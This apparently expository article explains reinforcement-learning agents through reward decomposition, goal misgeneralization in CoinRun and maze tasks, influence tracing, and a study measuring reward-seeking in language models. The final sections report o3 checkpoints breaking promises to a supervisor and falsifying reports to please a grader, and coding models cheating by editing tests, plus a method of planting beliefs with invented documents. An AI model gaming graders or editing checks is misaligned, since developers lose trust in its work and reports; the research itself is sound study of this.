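A designer who fixes the split in advance can still use it to answer questions about a particular term in the code. Suppose the designer asks what would happen if energy counted double. With the original split, and with the forecasts otherwise unchanged, the robot's preference goes from +2 to −4 and it takes the other route. With the new split, the preference falls to 0, a tie. Both answers are right, because doubling "energy" means something different in each case. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* similarly groups rewards into types that mean something to people, while the agent still maximises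 their total.

The problem is more serious when somebody splits the reward afterwards. In their prompt, Kim and colleagues promised GPT-4.1 "a great reward if you correctly decompose the reward", as if there were one correct answer. Comparing totals can show that a split is wrong, but it gives no basis for choosing between two splits that both add up. A designer should therefore write down the split and its purpose before looking at the agent's choices. If another sensible split would change the main reason, the explanation should show both.

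### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn a goal that differs from the written reward, however carefully the designer splits that reward into parts. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

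The agent still picked up many coins on the way, but this is weak evidence that the coin was part of its objective. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A reward explanation wouldn't have revealed the problem during training. The reward has a single component, "coin", and the agent always collected the coin at the end of the level. If we renamed the component "end of level", the numbers in the training log and the critic's forecasts would stay the same. On a level with the coin in the middle, a chart could therefore show a tall "coin" bar for running right even as the agent ran past the coin.

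The training experiences are just as ambiguous, since every successful run ends at both the coin and the wall. An engineer could choose a more specific target function, such as the log-probability of running past a coin in a test level, but the highest-scoring experiences would probably still be ordinary successful runs. That could correctly identify the source of the habit, but it wouldn't explain why the agent learned to go right rather than to seek the coin.

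Langosco and colleagues compare this problem to one in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Some reward functions, such as two that differ only in scale, cannot be told apart because they always favour the same behaviour. Others favour the same behaviour in the situations observed so far but different behaviour elsewhere. Moving 4 points from delivery to energy is like changing the scale, because the robot acts the same way in every building and no experiment can show which split is right. The coin and the end of the level are different goals, and an experimenter can test which one the agent pursues by moving the coin.

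### What the critic had learned

Langosco and colleagues also averaged the critic's value estimates over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they mapped how sensitive the critic's estimate was to different parts of the image, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

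The critic and the policy had also learned different things. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the agent kept running right, through the wall, all 114 times it reached it. The policy had learned to move right, not to be at the wall as the critic's values implied. A chart of the critic's forecasts would therefore have misled us about the policy's goal even if we had known to read "coin" as "wall".

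Comparing the critic's forecasts with actual returns would reveal its mistake only on levels where the coin is somewhere other than at the wall. On the training levels, the coin is at the wall, so a forecast of 10 points there is correct.

Another approach is to find which parts of the state each component value depends on. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, criticise reward decomposition for leaving this out. For each reward component, their method learns a mask that keeps the features needed to predict that component and removes as much else as possible. This could reveal that a "coin" forecast depends on the wall. But on the original CoinRun levels, either the coin or the wall would be enough to predict the reward, so the mask might keep the coin while the policy used the wall.

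Sometimes the agent's goal has no reward component. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. A reward component for chests would explain the value of the first few keys, but in the new levels it would also attribute the value of the extra keys to chests, even though there would be none left for them to open.

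### Training that separates the goals

The most direct remedy is to vary the training levels. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20%. Such limited variation may not be enough in other tasks. In a maze where Langosco and colleagues placed cheese near the upper right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

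In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level can never provide a training signal against the proxy.

Suppose 1% of training levels distinguish the goals, and an agent's return on each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, or at most 0.01 on average across all levels. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can end with this agent. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, so it doesn't conflict with the success of the 2% fix in CoinRun.

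Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If an agent ignores the cheese, this procedure will move the cheese away from the corner. An agent whose largest shortfall is within a small margin of the smallest achievable is provably close to optimal on any mix of the levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary training, but didn't always prevent it. These methods also need a designer who can generate the distinguishing levels and reward the agent correctly in them.

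When training is consistent with two goals, the agent's choice between them can depend on details that neither the reward nor the experiences determine alone. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, and gave some of them a second stage of training on another object. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting.

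Shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. No one could have predicted either result from a component called "yellow line".

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage often survived the second, and that swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences, so training history is informative after all. They built a simple model of how a few variables describing an agent's preferences change during training, and fitted it to the behaviour of the agents they had tested. It predicted the preferences of other agents well, including some trained in ways it hadn't been fitted to. However, fitting it requires behavioural tests of many similar agents, which an engineer with one large model won't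 have.

### Tracing a component value to experiences

The combination that Milani and colleagues proposed, tracing each component value to experiences, would ideally also reveal which experiences to remove to change a particular estimate. They don't give a formula, but the pieces are already in place. To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, the target function for component c is the entry in the reward difference explanation:

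f_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

The TracIn score of experience z is then

I_c(z) = Σ η · ( ∇f_c · g(z) ),

where g(z) is now the experience's push on the critic's parameters. Adding these scores over all the components gives the experience's score for the overall preference, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

For the robot at the fork, assume the critic is a table with the correct values and a learning rate of 0.1. The slip value of the short branch is −2. If the robot slips, the update lowers this value to −2.2, which adds 0.2 to the slip advantage of the long branch. A crossing without a slip raises it to −1.8 and reduces that advantage by 0.2. Neither crossing changes the energy or delivery values, because they were already correct. A designer could therefore see that a slip favoured the long branch through the slip component alone.

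The score misses any effect an experience has on a state's value by first changing the value of a later state. Suppose the robot takes the short branch once and finds the door jammed, so it gets no delivery reward. The update lowers the delivery value just before the door from 10 to 9 but does not change the values at the fork. The next time the robot crosses the patch, the fork's delivery value for the short branch falls from 9 to 8.91. TracIn attributes that change to the ordinary crossing and gives the jammed-door experience a score of zero. A method that tracks the change through later updates, as RL-IF does, would be a better basis.

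An agent trained with PPO needs another change, because PPO's critic normally estimates the value of states, not actions, and the targets that Hu and colleagues use concern the policy. An engineer would need to add action values for each component and score experiences by how they trained the critic. Since the policy can diverge from the critic's estimates, as it did in CoinRun, the engineer should also check whether the same experiences changed the action's probability.

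No one appears to have published the full method, but two projects come close. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) trains an *influence predictor* for each source of reward alongside the agent. To answer a question such as "why didn't you go up?", the system simulates both routes and compares the predictors' outputs along them. The explanation might be that going up passes near some stairs. In a user study, people who saw these explanations predicted the agent's actions better than people who saw other standard types of explanation.

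Each predictor learns from the agent's experiences, but it doesn't identify which ones mattered. It also isn't a component value. Its update uses the absolute size of the reward and the next action with the highest predicted influence:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ · max over a′ of U_c(s′, a′).

For a penalty, the predictor therefore assumes that the agent will head straight for the danger. If the robot is three steps from stairs that carry a 1-point penalty, the influence is 0.81 at a discount factor of 0.9, even if the robot would never go there. The number is useful for measuring how close the danger is, but it doesn't show how much the agent expects to lose.

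Irfan and colleagues trace an agent's preference to individual experiences. Their driving agent has only total action values, but removing just the penalty for an event, as in episode 435, isolates one part of the reward.

They applied this to 47 decisions that came shortly before one of the edited agents failed. For each decision, they looked for the smallest group of penalised events that would change the original agent's choice if the events, or only their penalties, were removed. In 46 cases, removing the group made the original agent choose the same action as the failing agent, and in 25 of the 47 a single event was enough to change its choice. In 15 of the 46 successful groups, the events were in the state that the rejected action leads to. A direct TracIn score would miss this indirect influence.

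Many of the agent's choices were near ties, which partly explains why such small groups could change them. Removing the same number of penalised events from elsewhere never changed the choice, but this is a weak control for an agent that stores its values in a table, because distant entries seldom affect the one being tested. A better control was to remove ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state. This changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed, so the penalised events weren't always the only support for a decision.

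Exact replay of a tabular agent would be a good first test for the full method. An experimenter could give the agent component values, remove one event, replay the training, and compare the change in each component with the influence score for that component. Even if the changes and scores matched perfectly, the method would explain only the critic's forecasts. In CoinRun, for example, it would trace a "coin" value to runs that ended at both the coin and the wall.

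### Setting the grader against the developer

The question about the coin also applies to language models trained by reinforcement learning. The *grader*, the automatic process that scores a model's answers, usually rewards what the developers want. A model can therefore do well either by trying to do what they want or by trying to get a high score from the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these aims by changing what a model believes about its grader. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which these beliefs affect the model's behaviour.

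Telling the model what the grader rewards isn't reliable, because the model may not treat the claim as true or may recognise that it is being tested. The researchers instead fine-tune it on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, written as if the claim were true. The documents describe what people prefer or graders reward but never show a model acting on this information, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

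One belief isn't enough either. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, it may have inferred that users like the style too. The documents therefore give another party, such as the user or the developer, the opposite preference. The researchers train two copies of the model with the preferences swapped and compare how often each shows a feature f:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't.

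The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. Some documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others claimed the reverse.

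| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader wants the task finished | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint did what it believed the grader wanted 89% of the time, averaged over the two conditions, compared with 58% for the early one. The result was similar in a task about falsifying reports. On neutral choices of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, the grader gap also grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed little. The growth in the grader gap was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

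To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the user or the developer. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But on the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suggest that its training was weaker and that the original model already favoured the grader. Whatever the cause, a change in the gap from one version of a model to another is safer evidence than the gap in a single version.

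They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average grader gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second. This matched Redwood's impression that the first model had developed a stronger tendency to cheat.

The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning could also change more than the model's beliefs. A small gap could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it failed to recall the documents. The test also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal.

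### Finding the goal and finding its source

A test like this can show what a model does when the grader and the developer disagree, which ordinary training data can't show if the two always agreed. Splitting the reward into components wouldn't help, because a component called "tests passed" would have the same value for two models that write the same code, even if only one of them would cheat when it could. The behavioural test also doesn't need a critic, the reward code or the training log.

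But the test doesn't explain particular choices. If a model breaks a promise, accurate component values could show whether it expected more reward from passing the tests or from finishing quickly, but a grader gap can't. An engineer who wants to change the training also needs to know which training tasks made the late checkpoint more sensitive to the grader than the early one, and the test can't identify them.

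The engineer could then use attribution to search for the cause, with the log-probability of breaking the promise as the target function. The engineer would hold the invented documents and test prompts fixed, score the tasks used between the two checkpoints, and retrain from the early checkpoint without the highest-scoring tasks. If those tasks mattered, the grader gap should grow less than it does when the same number of random tasks are removed. The retraining is essential because Nautiyal found that attribution methods struggled even with a planted word. As with sycophancy, the cause may be spread across many tasks, so the engineer should also try removing whole types of task.
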